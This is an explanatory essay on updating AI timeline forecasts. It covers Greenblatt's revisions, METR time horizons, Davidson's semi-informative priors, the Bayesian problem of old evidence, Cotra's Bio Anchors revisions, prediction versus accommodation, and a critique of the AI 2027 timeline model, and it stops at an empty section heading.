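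A reader asked Greenblatt whether he was overreacting to one disappointing model, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run rather than as capable as possible. Greenblatt replied in the comments at Redwood Research (2025) that most of the update came from the year as a whole and that GPT-5 was only the occasion for writing it up. Many other people seem to have reacted to the model itself. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Rob Wiblin (2026), who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, recalls that GPT-5 was exactly on trend and that the public still regarded it as a massive flop. He also describes how the mood reversed two months after October 2025, when programmers tried Claude Opus 4.5. On one broad index of AI ability, progress had been two to three times faster since September 2024 than before, so the trend had changed much less than people's opinions.

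### One strong model, then several

That November, between his two big updates, Greenblatt wrote down what a much faster timeline would imply. Anthropic had forecast "powerful AI", with abilities at or above those of Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he gave this forecast about a 6% chance of coming true and worked backwards from it to dated milestones. If the forecast was right, by March 2026 AI should succeed at most engineering tasks that take a person at the company a day. By June it should manage most two-week tasks and make research engineers almost three times as productive, and by December it should have automated research engineering.

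For comparison, he extended METR's trend, which pointed to a 50% time horizon of about 16 hours by the end of 2026. Claude Mythos Preview passed 16 hours by May. Part of that lead may exist because METR changed its tasks in January, which raised its estimate for GPT-5 by more than half. Even so, the results had moved from the steady trend towards the faster view. They still fell short of the faster view, since Kokotajlo estimated in August that AI was making coding only about twice as fast.

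Greenblatt had already changed his forecast by then. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026), he raised his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 (the "start of 2029" in his earlier forecasts) from about 15% to just under 30%, and gave a more exact figure of perhaps 26% in a footnote. Going from 15% to 26% is an update of about one bit in favour of automation by that date. His August update had been about 0.9 bits against it, so he was roughly back to his forecast from the beginning of 2025.

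Two models from late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2, had performed well above his expectations. He didn't think this alone justified much of an update, because some models will always be larger jumps than others. Then Opus 4.6, and probably two more versions of Codex, beat his expectations again, even though he had already raised them.

The reason for waiting is easy to show if a forecaster expects a certain pace and is unsure of it, and individual models scatter around whatever the true pace is. Let both uncertainties be normal distributions, and let the scatter have twice the standard deviation of the forecaster's uncertainty about the pace. If k models come in above the original expectation by an average amount d, the estimate of the pace should rise by

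d × k / (k + 4)

One strong model moves the estimate by a fifth of the surprise, two move it by a third, and four move it by half. Random scatter could easily produce one jump, but it would rarely produce four in the same direction. The formula assumes the jumps are independent, though jumps in successive models from one company may share a cause, such as a better training method. Greenblatt partly dealt with this by comparing Opus 4.6 with what he expected after seeing Opus 4.5.

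Other evidence supported the same conclusion. Greenblatt had seen AI complete software tasks that would take people months or years, as long as the AI could check its own work with little effort and didn't need new ideas. He had expected the 50% time horizon on such tasks to be about four times METR's figure, and now put it at around 20 times. In his own tests, AI did what looked like three to twelve months of useful work on each of two very large software projects. He also expected the companies to use more computing power for training in 2026. He now thought progress that year would be faster than in 2025, though he had previously expected it to be a little slower.

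Some of what he saw pointed towards later dates. The AI systems he used to automate safety research often made poor choices, and their judgment was improving much more slowly than their ability to carry out tasks. Most AI research at the companies needs judgment or expensive experiments, so success on tasks that are easy to check would speed it up only moderately. An update of about one bit therefore looks reasonable. That would have been too large a response to a single strong model, but it's small for someone who had been wrong by a factor of five about what AI could do on these tasks.

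Greenblatt also tried to avoid counting one effect twice. More useful AI makes AI research faster, but his dates already assumed this would happen as AI approached full automation. He updated because AI had got that far earlier than he expected. Anthropic had also described a fourfold increase in its staff's productivity. In another April post, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt said he would "radically shorten" his timelines if that increase were real.

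### When one step goes as expected

An on-trend result can also move the median date earlier. In a footnote to the April update, Greenblatt wrote that time horizons on easily checked tasks had begun to grow faster than exponentially somewhat earlier than his median forecast for when this would happen. He noted that his timelines would have shortened even if it had happened exactly at his median, because he had made them much longer to allow for delays in many different factors.

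Suppose a project has two independent steps, each with a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking five. The median for each step is one year, but there is only a 36% chance that both take one year, so the median for the whole project is six years. If the first step takes one year, matching its median, the chance of completing the project in two years rises from 36% to 60%, and the project's median drops from six years to two.

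This doesn't break conservation of expected evidence. The average expected length of the project was 5.2 years. It falls to 3.6 if the first step takes one year and would have risen to 7.6 if that step had taken five. Weighted by their probabilities, the two outcomes average 5.2. The median can jump because it doesn't depend on how long the delays are.

The same effect makes it risky to subtract one median from another. Greenblatt's median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI was about three and a half years after his median for "AI R&D parity", a slightly weaker milestone than full automation. But if parity came before 2035, he expected the remaining step to take only about 1.75 years.

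### A year in which the milestone does not arrive

Forecasters also learn something from each year that passes without the milestone, even if they see no other results. Suppose you give a milestone a 20% chance of arriving before 2028 and a 50% chance of arriving before 2031. If 2028 begins without it, you have to drop the 20% and rescale what is left:

P(before 2031 | not before 2028) = (0.50 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.375

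The chance of arrival before 2031 has fallen from 50% to 37.5%. The chance of arrival from 2028 to 2030 has risen from 30% to 37.5%, because those years now make up a larger share of the remaining forecast. Your new median is the date by which you had previously given arrival a 60% chance, halfway between 100% and the 20% you had given to arrival before 2028.

If a period passes without the event you forecast, this alone can only move your median date later, and the shift is small if you gave that period little probability. In his August forecast, Kokotajlo gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027. If it hadn't arrived by then, and nothing else had changed, his median would have moved from November 2027 to the date by which he had given it a 55% chance of arriving.

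Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, describe how the two probabilities can move apart. Tourists are waiting at a stop late in the evening and think there is a 60% chance that the buses are still running. If so, one is equally likely to come in any of the six five-minute intervals between 11:30 and midnight. At 11:30 there is a 10% chance that it will come in the next five minutes. With a starting probability L, n intervals and i of them gone without a bus, the chances are

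bus comes at all = L(n − i) / (n − iL)

bus comes in the next interval = L / (n − iL)

By 11:45 the chance that a bus will come at all has dropped to 43%, but the chance that it will come in the next five minutes has risen to 14%. At 11:55 both are 20%. The tourists can be right both to grow more doubtful that a bus will come and to watch the road more closely.

The chance for the next interval rises because the tourists know that the bus must come by midnight if it comes at all. Nobody has a deadline like that for AI. A forecaster could instead assume that the milestone, if it hasn't arrived yet, has the same chance of arriving every year. At 10% a year, the median is always about 6.6 years ahead. At the start of 2027 the forecaster's median will be mid-2033, and if the milestone hasn't arrived by the start of 2030, it will be mid-2036. The forecaster has followed the rules of probability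 and kept the same yearly chance throughout, though from outside this could look like repeatedly postponing a failed prediction.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

The constant-chance forecaster learns nothing about the yearly chance because they are already certain of it. A forecaster who is unsure of it should lower their estimate each year the milestone fails to arrive. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, uses this idea to ask what someone should have believed about AGI if they knew only how much effort had gone into AI research since 1956 and that nobody had built AGI yet.

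He starts from Laplace's rule of succession, which treats every chance of success between 0 and 1 as equally plausible at first. After n failures, the chance of success on the next try is 1 / (n + 2). Counting each of the 64 years up to 2020 as one failure gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20% chance by 2036. But the rule also implies that in 1956, AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within one year and a 91% chance within ten, which is far too optimistic for such an ambitious project.

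Davidson therefore lets the user choose the chance of success on the first try, 1/N, and a second number, v, which sets how firmly they hold it. You can think of v as a number of imaginary successes seen before the research began, along with v(N − 1) imaginary failures. After n real failures, the chance on the next try is the share of successes among all the tries, real and imaginary:

v / (vN + n) = 1 / (N + n/v)

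If v is very large, the real failures barely move the chance from 1/N, so the constant-chance forecast is a special case. With v equal to 1, the median wait starts at N − 1 tries and grows by one try after every failure. If each try is a year, every year without AGI moves the median date two years later.

The table compares three forecasters who all start with a 10% chance that the milestone will arrive in the first year. The first is certain that it will arrive within ten years and thinks every year equally likely.

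| Assumption | Chance for the next year, at the start | The same after five years without it | Median wait at the start | Median wait after five years without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain within ten years | 10% | 20% | 5 years | 2.5 years |
| Constant 10% a year | 10% | 10% | 6.6 years | 6.6 years |
| Davidson, with N = 10 and v = 1 | 10% | 6.7% | 9 years | 14 years |

All three see the same five years of failure but end up with very different expectations. Someone who says that AI's failure to arrive should lengthen timelines, or that AI must be "due" by now, is relying on one of these assumptions, often without stating it.

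Davidson preferred a first-year chance of about 1 in 300 for AGI, based on rough comparisons with other ambitious technologies. With v equal to 1, that gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. A low first-year chance also makes the failures less informative, because someone who never expected quick success should not be very surprised when it doesn't happen. The 64 failures cut the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. Davidson concluded that the lack of AGI so far was not strong evidence against AGI by 2036.

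When Davidson counted increases in the computing power used to develop AI as tries, instead of years, his central estimate rose from 4% to 15%, because computing power was growing so fast that he expected many more tries by 2036. Each failure lowers the chance per try, but the chance per year can still rise if the year contains enough tries. Davidson's overall estimate, averaged over several versions including one in which AGI is impossible, was about 8%, and plausible choices gave anything from 1% to 18%.

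A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* called the approach useless because AGI has no clear "first trial". The objection is fair if you take the trials literally, but Davidson says in the report that they are only a way to produce a distribution over the total effort needed, and that you can judge the distribution directly. A more serious limitation, which he acknowledges, is that the method leaves out all evidence about how close AI is to AGI. He left it out deliberately because he meant the result to be a prior that people would then update on other evidence.

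METR's time horizons and the other results of 2025 and 2026 are evidence of this kind, so a forecaster could start from Davidson's prior and update on them. The forecaster should not also adjust separately for the passing of time, because calling a year on trend already implies that AI didn't automate its own research during it. Making both adjustments would count that fact twice and produce dates that are too late.

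## Results already known: the problem of old evidence

Davidson's method has a forecaster set aside almost everything they know about AI, form a prior, and then add the evidence back. The last step is hard because Bayes' rule covers how to respond to a fact when you learn it, but you learned most of the facts about AI years ago, and your present credences already reflect them, well or badly. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence. Expected results raise a milder form of it, because someone who is 95% sure of a result already treats it almost as a known fact.

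### Glymour's argument

The standard example is the orbit of Mercury. The planet's perihelion, its closest point to the Sun, shifts a little with every orbit, and faster than Newton's theory of gravity can explain. Astronomers had known this for over half a century when Einstein showed in 1915 that his new theory, general relativity, explained it. Other physicists found the argument very powerful. Glymour (1980), in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, pointed out that Bayesians seem unable to agree with them.

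Call the theory T and the known fact about Mercury e. In 1915 physicists were certain of e, so P(e) = 1. They were just as certain of it on the assumption that T was true, so P(e | T) = 1. Bayes' rule then gives

P(T | e) = P(T) × P(e | T) / P(e) = P(T) × 1 / 1 = P(T)

Bayesians usually hold that a fact supports a theory if it raises the theory's probability. Conditioning on a fact that is already known leaves that probability unchanged, so by this definition Mercury's orbit did not support general relativity. Copernicus could not have supported his theory with observations that astronomers had been making for millennia, and Newton could not have supported his with Kepler's laws.

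Glymour argues that it barely helps to point out that nobody should be absolutely certain of a measurement. If T implies e, then P(T | e) = P(T) / P(e), which is the same ceiling that applies to expected results. At a credence of 99.9% in e, the theory's probability can rise by only about a thousandth of its value. Switching to likelihood ratios makes no difference. If T still implies e and you have even odds on T, an overall probability of 99.9% for e means that its probability without T is 99.8%, so the ratio is 1.002.

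### Two questions about one fact

Christensen (1999), in *Measuring Confirmation*, imagines a man who wants to know if there are deer in a nearby wood. He finds droppings there and becomes almost certain that there are. Soon afterwards he finds a shed antler, which hardly changes his confidence because it had so little room left to rise.

Having already found the droppings, the man should change his mind very little when he finds the antler. But the antler supports the belief that deer live there about as well as the droppings do. The philosopher Ellery Eells proposed that a fact is evidence for you if it raised your credence at some time in the past. Christensen objects that this would make the droppings good evidence and the antler poor evidence merely because the man happened to find the droppings first.

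People who argue about AI often confuse whether a result supports a view with whether it gives them reason to become more confident in that view now. A researcher may be right that the success of larger and larger models strongly supports some view of AI and still have no reason to become more confident in it today.

The same gap appears with a result that was expected but not yet known. Suppose you have a credence of 0.5 in a view that implied a result, and the rival view gave the result a probability of 0.9. The overall probability was 0.95, so your credence rises to 0.5 / 0.95, or 0.526. If the result had failed, your credence would have dropped to 0. There are two natural ways to turn this into a measure of support:

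posterior − prior = 0.526 − 0.500 = 0.026

posterior − what it would have been on failure = 0.526 − 0 = 0.526

Christensen and the philosopher James Joyce proposed the second measure in the same year. It adds the small gain you made to the large loss you avoided. Joyce calls what it measures "effective evidence" in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bayes' Theorem*.

Christensen also derives the second measure from the first. The first measure is small partly because your credence in the result could rise by only 0.05, from 0.95 to 1. Dividing the first measure by 0.05 corrects for this and gives 0.526 again (0.0263 / 0.05). The second measure therefore stays at 0.526 as you become surer that the result is genuine, while the first shrinks, falling to 0.0005 once you are 99.9% sure.

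The table varies only the probability of the result under the rival view. The 0.526 is neither the size of the update nor a score against that view.

| Rival's probability for the result | Posterior | Posterior − prior | Posterior − credence on failure | Evidence against the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.503 | 0.003 | 0.503 | 0.01 bits |
| 0.90 | 0.526 | 0.026 | 0.526 | 0.15 bits |
| 0.50 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.667 | 1 bit |
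| 0.10 | 0.909 | 0.409 | 0.909 | 3.3 bits |

In the top row, the two views predicted the result almost equally strongly, yet the second measure is still about a half. When a view implies a result, the second measure always equals the posterior, so it can never fall below the prior. A high value means that the result's failure would have counted heavily against the view, but it might have counted almost as heavily against its rivals.

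### Imagining that you did not know the fact

One answer to Glymour is to measure how much a fact supports a hypothesis by starting from what you would have believed without the fact. The philosopher Colin Howson once tried this by subtracting the fact from what is known, as Deborah Mayo recalls in *The Conversion of Subjective Bayesian, Colin Howson* (2017). This is easy for a coin. If you toss it three times and get two heads, you use the probability of two heads before you tossed it, and nobody thinks you should use 1.

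Glymour objects that science seldom has such a clear "before". Urbain Le Verrier first calculated Mercury's extra shift in the middle of the nineteenth century. Simon Newcomb got a substantially larger figure around 1890, but both men had used an approximation that could have introduced a mathematical error. Eric Doolittle ruled that out in 1912 with a different method. Confidence in the fact grew in stages, so there is no obvious date to go back to. And if judging Einstein's theory had required physicists to know what they would have believed in 1850, they would all have had to study the history of astronomy first.

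Glymour does describe a procedure that he thinks would at least be consistent. You lower your credence in the fact to some earlier value q, adjust your other beliefs to match, and then condition on the fact again. The adjusted credence in the theory is

P′(T) = q × P(T | e) + (1 − q) × P(T | not e)

In the example above, setting q to 0.95 takes your credence in the view back to 0.50, so the result appears to have added 0.026. Setting q to 0.5 takes it back to 0.263, and the apparent gain is 0.263. The apparent support therefore depends on q, and for a fact that people came to accept gradually, nobody knows what q should be. Christensen's measure avoids this difficulty because dividing each gain by 1 − q gives 0.526 both times. Whatever q you choose, you end up back at 0.526, so the procedure estimates how much of your present credence rests on the fact but gives you no reason to raise that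 credence.

The objection is worse for AI, because past results have influenced who makes forecasts. Take someone who began working on AI in 2021 because GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had impressed them. If GPT-3 had never existed, they might have had no opinion about AI timelines. Companies would also have invested less in large models, so the forecaster's imagined credence would depend on a different history. Christensen makes the general point that what a person would have believed without a fact can depend on things unrelated to the evidence.

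### Learning what a theory implies

The standard reply to Glymour, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, is that Einstein did learn something in 1915. He already knew how Mercury moved, but he did not know that general relativity implied it until he did the calculation. Daniel Garber, Richard Jeffrey and Ilkka Niiniluoto each proposed in 1983 that Einstein should condition on this logical discovery rather than on Mercury's motion.

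A forecaster can use the same idea. Suppose your credence in short timelines is 30%, and you check whether facts you already know about coding models imply that AI could soon speed up AI research. You think the argument has an 80% chance of holding if short timelines are right and a 40% chance if they are not. If it holds, your credence should rise to 0.24 / 0.52, or 46%. If it fails, it should drop to 0.06 / 0.48, or 12.5%.

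The probability-weighted average of the two is 30%. Conservation of expected evidence therefore applies to thinking as well as to news. A researcher who is sure beforehand that an afternoon of thought will shorten their timeline should shorten it before starting.

One objection is that ordinary probability theory does not allow this kind of learning. Its axioms require a credence of 1 in every logical truth, so a perfectly consistent reasoner would have known from the start what general relativity implied. Bas van Fraassen argued that the 1983 proposals contradict themselves, because they rely on those axioms while allowing doubts about logic. This seems tolerable for a human forecaster, since nobody works out every consequence of what they know, but it means the usual guarantees of consistency no longer fully apply.

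John Earman raised a different difficulty with the example of a physics student. The first thing she hears about general relativity is that it explains Mercury's orbit, and she is right to trust Newton's theory less afterwards. No discovery about logic can account for her change of mind, because she had never thought about general relativity before and so was never unsure whether it explained the orbit. Many people are in her position with AI, since they first hear of a view, such as the idea that AI improves predictably with more computing power, together with the chart that it explains.

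The 1983 version also required the theory to imply the fact with certainty. Hartmann and Fitelson relaxed some of its assumptions in *A New Garber-Style Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence* (2015), and Jan Sprenger offered a similar solution that year. Both solutions allow a theory to explain a fact by making it probable. This matters here because views of AI almost never imply a result outright. But David Kinney argues in *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* that these newer solutions are either unsound or poorly motivated. Howson rejects the whole approach in *Putting on the Garber Style?* and holds that classical Bayesian theory already has a straightforward solution.

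Eva and Hartmann (2019) consider none of the earlier solutions definitive. In *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, they suggest that a theory gains support when people become more confident that nothing else can account for the known facts. That fits a common experience in forecasting. You can learn a lot about an old trend by trying and failing to explain it with a rival view. If the rival explains the trend perfectly well, your favourite view should lose some of the credit you had given it.

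### Keeping the two questions apart

The remaining answer is to use a separate measure for each question. Joyce thinks the two measures capture "contrasting, but equally legitimate, ways of thinking about evidential relevance". The small number measures how much you should change your mind, and the large one measures how much your present belief depends on the fact.

Earman rejected this measure because it gives the same large score to every fact that you are certain of and that a theory implies. Mercury's extra shift would support general relativity no better than the fact that planets stay in orbit, which Newton's theory explains equally well.

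Christensen found another problem in the deer example. Once the man has found both the droppings and the antler, the measure gives each almost no credit, because either one alone would make him confident of the deer. Yet the statement that he found at least one of them gets a high score. A forecaster who believes in steady progress because of a dozen successful models would likewise conclude that no single model supports the belief. They should ask what they would believe if all of the models had been disappointing.

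Climenhaga (2012), in *A problem for the alternative difference measure of confirmation*, gives the example of a detective who finds a murder weapon in a forest, which raises the probability that the killer escaped through the forest from 50% to 99.9%. If the detective reports that the weapon was "in the forest", the alternative difference measure is 0.77. If the detective instead reports the exact sector, one of a hundred, the measure drops to 0.50, because failing to find the weapon in that one sector would have meant little. The likelihood ratio is 700 either way. The extra detail has no bearing on where the killer went, so it should not weaken the evidence, and Climenhaga doubts that the measure captures any useful sense of support.

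These objections are good reasons not to rank evidence by the second measure. Asking what you would believe now if a result had not occurred is still useful, because people forget to ask this about results they expected. The likelihood ratio is better for comparing views, provided that you use the probabilities that people holding those views gave before anyone knew the result. Forecasters already do this without addressing Glymour's problem. They still use Christiano's 8% and Yudkowsky's 16%, rather than replacing both with 100% now that AI has won a gold medal.

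In later work, Climenhaga defends a similar view as a general theory. He argues that probabilities of this kind describe how strongly one statement supports another, regardless of what anyone believes. The difficulty for AI forecasters is working out those probabilities when no one wrote them down and the views are vague.

### Cotra's revision of 2022

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gave transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2036. Two years later she raised this to 35% and put her median at 2040. She calculated that the odds had roughly tripled, a change of 1.6 bits. She attributed this to her "observations and logical updates from thinking more", and said the thinking mattered more.

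She listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, and the first four came mainly from reflection and conversations with other researchers. In 2020 she had assumed that transformative AI would need to do nearly everything a remote worker can, scientific research in particular. She now thought that automating most of AI research would be enough, because the automated researchers would soon develop the remaining abilities. For example, if people would need ten more years to build an AI scientist, and AI then made the field ten times faster, the remaining work would take one year.

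This also changed her mind about training. She had thought the first transformative systems would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and that training them to do so would be very expensive. She had seen little evidence since 2020 that such training was getting cheaper. She concluded instead that AI could speed up AI research without learning that efficiently.

In both cases she drew a conclusion she could have drawn in 2020. This was legitimate learning if the argument is sound and she would have accepted the opposite conclusion had it failed. The argument could have failed. One reader objected that computing power limits AI research more than human labour does, and that the recent jumps on two of the benchmarks she cited came from applying huge amounts of computing power to fairly simple methods. Erdil still doubts a software-only singularity for a similar reason. Someone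 who finds that objection convincing should not make the same update.

Another of her corrections fixed a mistake about the past. She had underestimated by a factor of nearly ten how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. At the rate of improvement she assumed, a doubling every two and a half years, that is about eight years of hardware progress. Correcting the figure seems a good reason to move her dates, even though nothing new had happened.

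Some of her reasons did involve new events. AI had advanced faster than forecasters expected on several benchmarks, and deep learning had not stalled. Her model assumed by default that progress would continue, so she had expected the second result, and it made her only modestly more confident.

Readers also found consequences in her numbers that she may not have intended. She gave a 50% chance by 2040 and 60% by 2050, so the chance of arrival was 3.75 percentage points a year from 2036 to 2040 and then one point a year for the next decade. She might have defended the drop by arguing that companies could not keep increasing their spending so quickly, but a reader replied that so sharp a drop would require being very sure when the slowdown would come. A forecaster who smooths out such a drop has learned something about their own beliefs without needing any news from the laboratories.

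It can be hard to tell whether a known fact should lengthen or shorten a timeline. In 2022 the "Chinchilla" study found that the best use of a given amount of computing power was to train a model on more data than earlier work had suggested. One of Cotra's readers couldn't see how a better training method could lengthen anyone's timeline. Others explained that the effect depends on what you hold fixed. Cotra had based the size of the AI on estimates of the human brain, and training a model of that size in the best way now took more data and so more computation. If you fix the level of performance instead, a more efficient method shortens the timeline. Glymour thought that scientists really argue about this kind of connection between a fact and a theory, and that their degrees of belief are a side effect.

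Reflection goes wrong when people look for implications on only one side. Cotra admitted that she spent most of her time picturing fast progress and hardly any picturing slow progress, and suspected that social pressure had affected her estimate. If you examine ten arguments for an early date and two for a late one, you may judge each fairly and still settle on a date that is too early. Cotra also credited Carl Shulman with help on three of her first four reasons. That doesn't matter to a reader who can check the arguments, but anyone relying on expert agreement should not count those reasons as three separate opinions.

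### What the facts of 2020 could have shown about Bio Anchors

Cotra's 2020 forecast came from a report known as Bio Anchors. The report estimated the computation needed using biological comparisons, including one with a human brain and another with all the animal brains in the history of evolution. It then projected how fast the available computation would grow as companies spent more, chips became cheaper and algorithms became more efficient. The forecast date was when the available computation would meet the requirement, and the median fell in the early 2050s.

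In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander found that the report's assumptions had held up much better than its dates. AI kept improving as companies built larger data centres, and Cotra was close on both spending and the price of computation. Her largest error was to assume that algorithms became about 30% more efficient each year, when Epoch AI later estimated 200%. Because of this and smaller errors in the same direction, she forecast that effective computation would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

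Only part of that error was visible in 2020. Cotra relied mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved every 16 months. She chose a slower rate because she thought progress on narrow, popular benchmarks would overstate progress towards transformative AI. The table shows roughly how much this mattered, using a much simpler calculation than her model. It assumes constant growth and a gap of twelve orders of magnitude (a factor of a trillion).

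| Assumption about growth | Growth per year | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's figures | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| Her figures, with the 16-month halving time unadjusted | 4.6-fold | 18 |
| Her figures, with Epoch AI's estimate for algorithms | 8.3-fold | 13 |
| All of Epoch AI's estimates | 10.7-fold | 12 |

On these numbers, a reader in 2020 who rejected her adjustment could have removed about four of the ten years of error using a study she cited. Removing the other six required later evidence, including research that found algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like image recognition.

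That reader could also have noticed how uncertain the forecast was. Cotra wrote that algorithmic progress was the part of the model she had spent the least time on. The blogger Nostalgebraist noted this and warned that a complicated model can depend on one or two rough guesses. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that the model was overconfident because it used single values for quantities that nobody knew precisely. The model had given less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast at the time of Alexander's review. Neither critic needed a new AI system to see the problem, and a reader who accepted their criticism should have widened their distribution immediately.

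Bio Anchors' correct assumptions aren't evidence for its dates, because most people with shorter timelines had also predicted that larger models would keep improving. When the models did improve, those people had no reason to move towards the 2050s. Bio Anchors' credibility does depend heavily on that improvement, since the report would have been discredited without it. Yudkowsky, who had criticised the whole method, expected AI sooner because either existing techniques would soon succeed or someone would invent better ones. Alexander concludes that existing techniques did soon succeed. That supports Yudkowsky's earlier dates, though not his distrust of projections based on computing power.

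In 2025 John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's later version of the model, which accounts for AI speeding up its own development. The median moved from 2043 to 2030. Alexander notes that this "matches the current vibes", but the match is weak confirmation, because the rapid growth in computing power and algorithms helped create those expectations. Someone who had already shortened their timeline because of that growth should not shorten it again on learning that the corrected model gives 2030.

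## Predicting a result versus fitting it afterwards

Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into the Bio Anchors model after Epoch AI had measured them. If someone had published the same growth rates and predicted date in 2020, most people would now trust that person's model more, even though the equations would be identical. Philosophers distinguish prediction, where the theory comes before the result, from accommodation, where someone builds or adjusts a theory to fit a result they already know. They have argued since the nineteenth century about whether prediction supports a theory more than accommodation does.

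On one view, only the logical relation between a theory and the data determines how strongly the data support it. Bayes' rule uses the probability of the data under the theory, and that probability doesn't depend on when anyone wrote the theory down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) quotes John Maynard Keynes, who called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". Keynes thought it seems real because people who propose a theory before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and that the order adds no further support once that reason is counted.

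A claim built from the data can also be very well supported. The philosopher Deborah Mayo gives the example of a teacher who calculates the average of a class's test scores. The average would fit the scores whatever they were, but it is still correct. So fitting a forecast to the results afterwards is not enough reason to dismiss it.

### The person who calls the tosses

Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, argues that whether a hypothesis was stated before or after the data came in can matter even to a Bayesian. In his example, one person watches 99 tosses of an ordinary-looking coin, reports the results and predicts that the next toss will be heads. Another person writes down 100 results in advance, including heads for the last toss, and the first 99 all match. People Maher talked to gave heads on the last toss about a 50% chance in the first case and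 nearly 100% in the second.

Both people assert the same 100 results, and the same 99 have come true. But a person who is merely guessing can read back known results perfectly, and can almost never call 99 tosses in advance. Suppose you start with a small credence q that the person has a reliable method. After n correct calls,

P(reliable | n correct) = q / (q + (1 − q) × (1/2)^n)

If q starts at one in a thousand, ten correct calls raise it to 51%, and raise the chance that the next call is right to about 75%. After 99 correct calls, q is practically 1 even if it started at one in a trillion. This is an ordinary Bayesian update, and part of the evidence is that the person hadn't seen the tosses when calling them.

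Maher's example is Dmitri Mendeleyev, who in 1871 arranged the 62 elements in his table by atomic weight and described three undiscovered elements that would fill gaps. Chemists were sceptical until they found the first of the three. After they found the second, they expected the third. Two more elements added very little data to the original 62, so Maher concludes that the successful predictions had persuaded chemists that Mendeleyev's method worked.

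Marc Lange replied by changing the coin example. If the 99 tosses alternate between tails and heads, you expect the pattern to continue whether the person predicted the tosses or only watched them. An advance prediction is most useful when you can't see what connects the results. METR's time horizons lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so a forecaster who extends that line deserves little extra credit for having drawn it early. A forecast that combines many judgements is more like the irregular run of tosses, so it matters more whether it was made in advance.

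### Overfitting

Fitting known data can also tempt you to fit it too closely. Suppose a seedling grows exactly 2 cm a week, and you measure it imprecisely once a week for four weeks. You could fit the best straight line to your measurements, which has two adjustable numbers, or a cubic curve, which has four and can pass through every point.

| Week | True height (cm) | Measured | Straight line | Cubic |
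|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.3 | 2.15 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.6 | 4.05 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 6 | 6.4 | 5.95 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 8 | 7.7 | 7.85 | 7.7 |
| 5 | 10 | not yet | 9.75 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 12 | not yet | 11.65 | −6.2 |

The cubic fits the four measurements perfectly and then predicts that the seedling will shrink to less than nothing. It has overfitted, which means that it has treated measurement errors as part of the pattern. Statisticians guard against this by charging for each adjustable number. The Akaike score, for example, is the logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting curve gives to the data, minus the number of adjustable parameters. If your measurements are typically off by 0.4 cm, the cubic gains 1.4 points for its better fit and loses 2 for its extra parameters, so the line wins. (With only four points the score is a rough guide.)

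Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, use the risk of overfitting to explain when it matters that a theory predicted a result in advance. Penny builds a theory from the first part of a data set and correctly predicts the rest. Annie sees all the data first and builds a theory that fits it. Who predicted what makes no difference if you can inspect both theories and compute their scores. Otherwise, Penny's success is evidence that she didn't overfit, and you have no such evidence about Annie. They suggest that fitting known data is a bad method only when the modeller fails to guard against overfitting.

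### The timeline model behind AI 2027

The scenario *AI 2027* came with a model of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's coding work 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. In June 2025, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model's code and assumptions.

One of the model's two methods extended METR's 80% time horizon, starting from 15 minutes in 2025. The forecasters gave about 40% to a curve with a constant doubling time and about 40% to one on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, n doublings take

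4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 45 × (1 − 0.9^n) months

This never exceeds 45 months, however large n is, so the horizon becomes infinite 45 months after the start. titotal objected that this happens at the same time however capable AI is at the start. Lifland, for example, required a horizon of ten years for a superhuman coder. Reaching that takes about 16 doublings, or 37 months, from a horizon of 15 minutes, and 52 doublings, or 45 months, from 15 nanoseconds. A starting horizon 60 billion times shorter therefore delays the milestone by eight months. When a Reddit user ran the full simulation from 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date was still in 2026.

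The date on this curve therefore depends mainly on the first doubling time and the 10%. The forecasters gave a range for the doubling time but not for the 10%. They argued that longer tasks need fewer new skills, so going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be half as hard as going from one-hour tasks to one-week tasks. titotal found this argument underdeveloped and suspected that long tasks would be especially hard for AI because there are fewer worked examples to learn from.

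The critique also tested the model against past data. The model assumed that AI was already speeding up AI research. When run backwards, its equation implied that progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. But one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3–30% faster. The median curves also fit METR's earlier measurements poorly.

In the second method, the authors chose a ceiling and fitted an S-curve to scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, the curve had already almost levelled off. But the simulation used each forecaster's own range of dates for when AI would master the benchmark, not the fitted curve.

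### What the authors conceded

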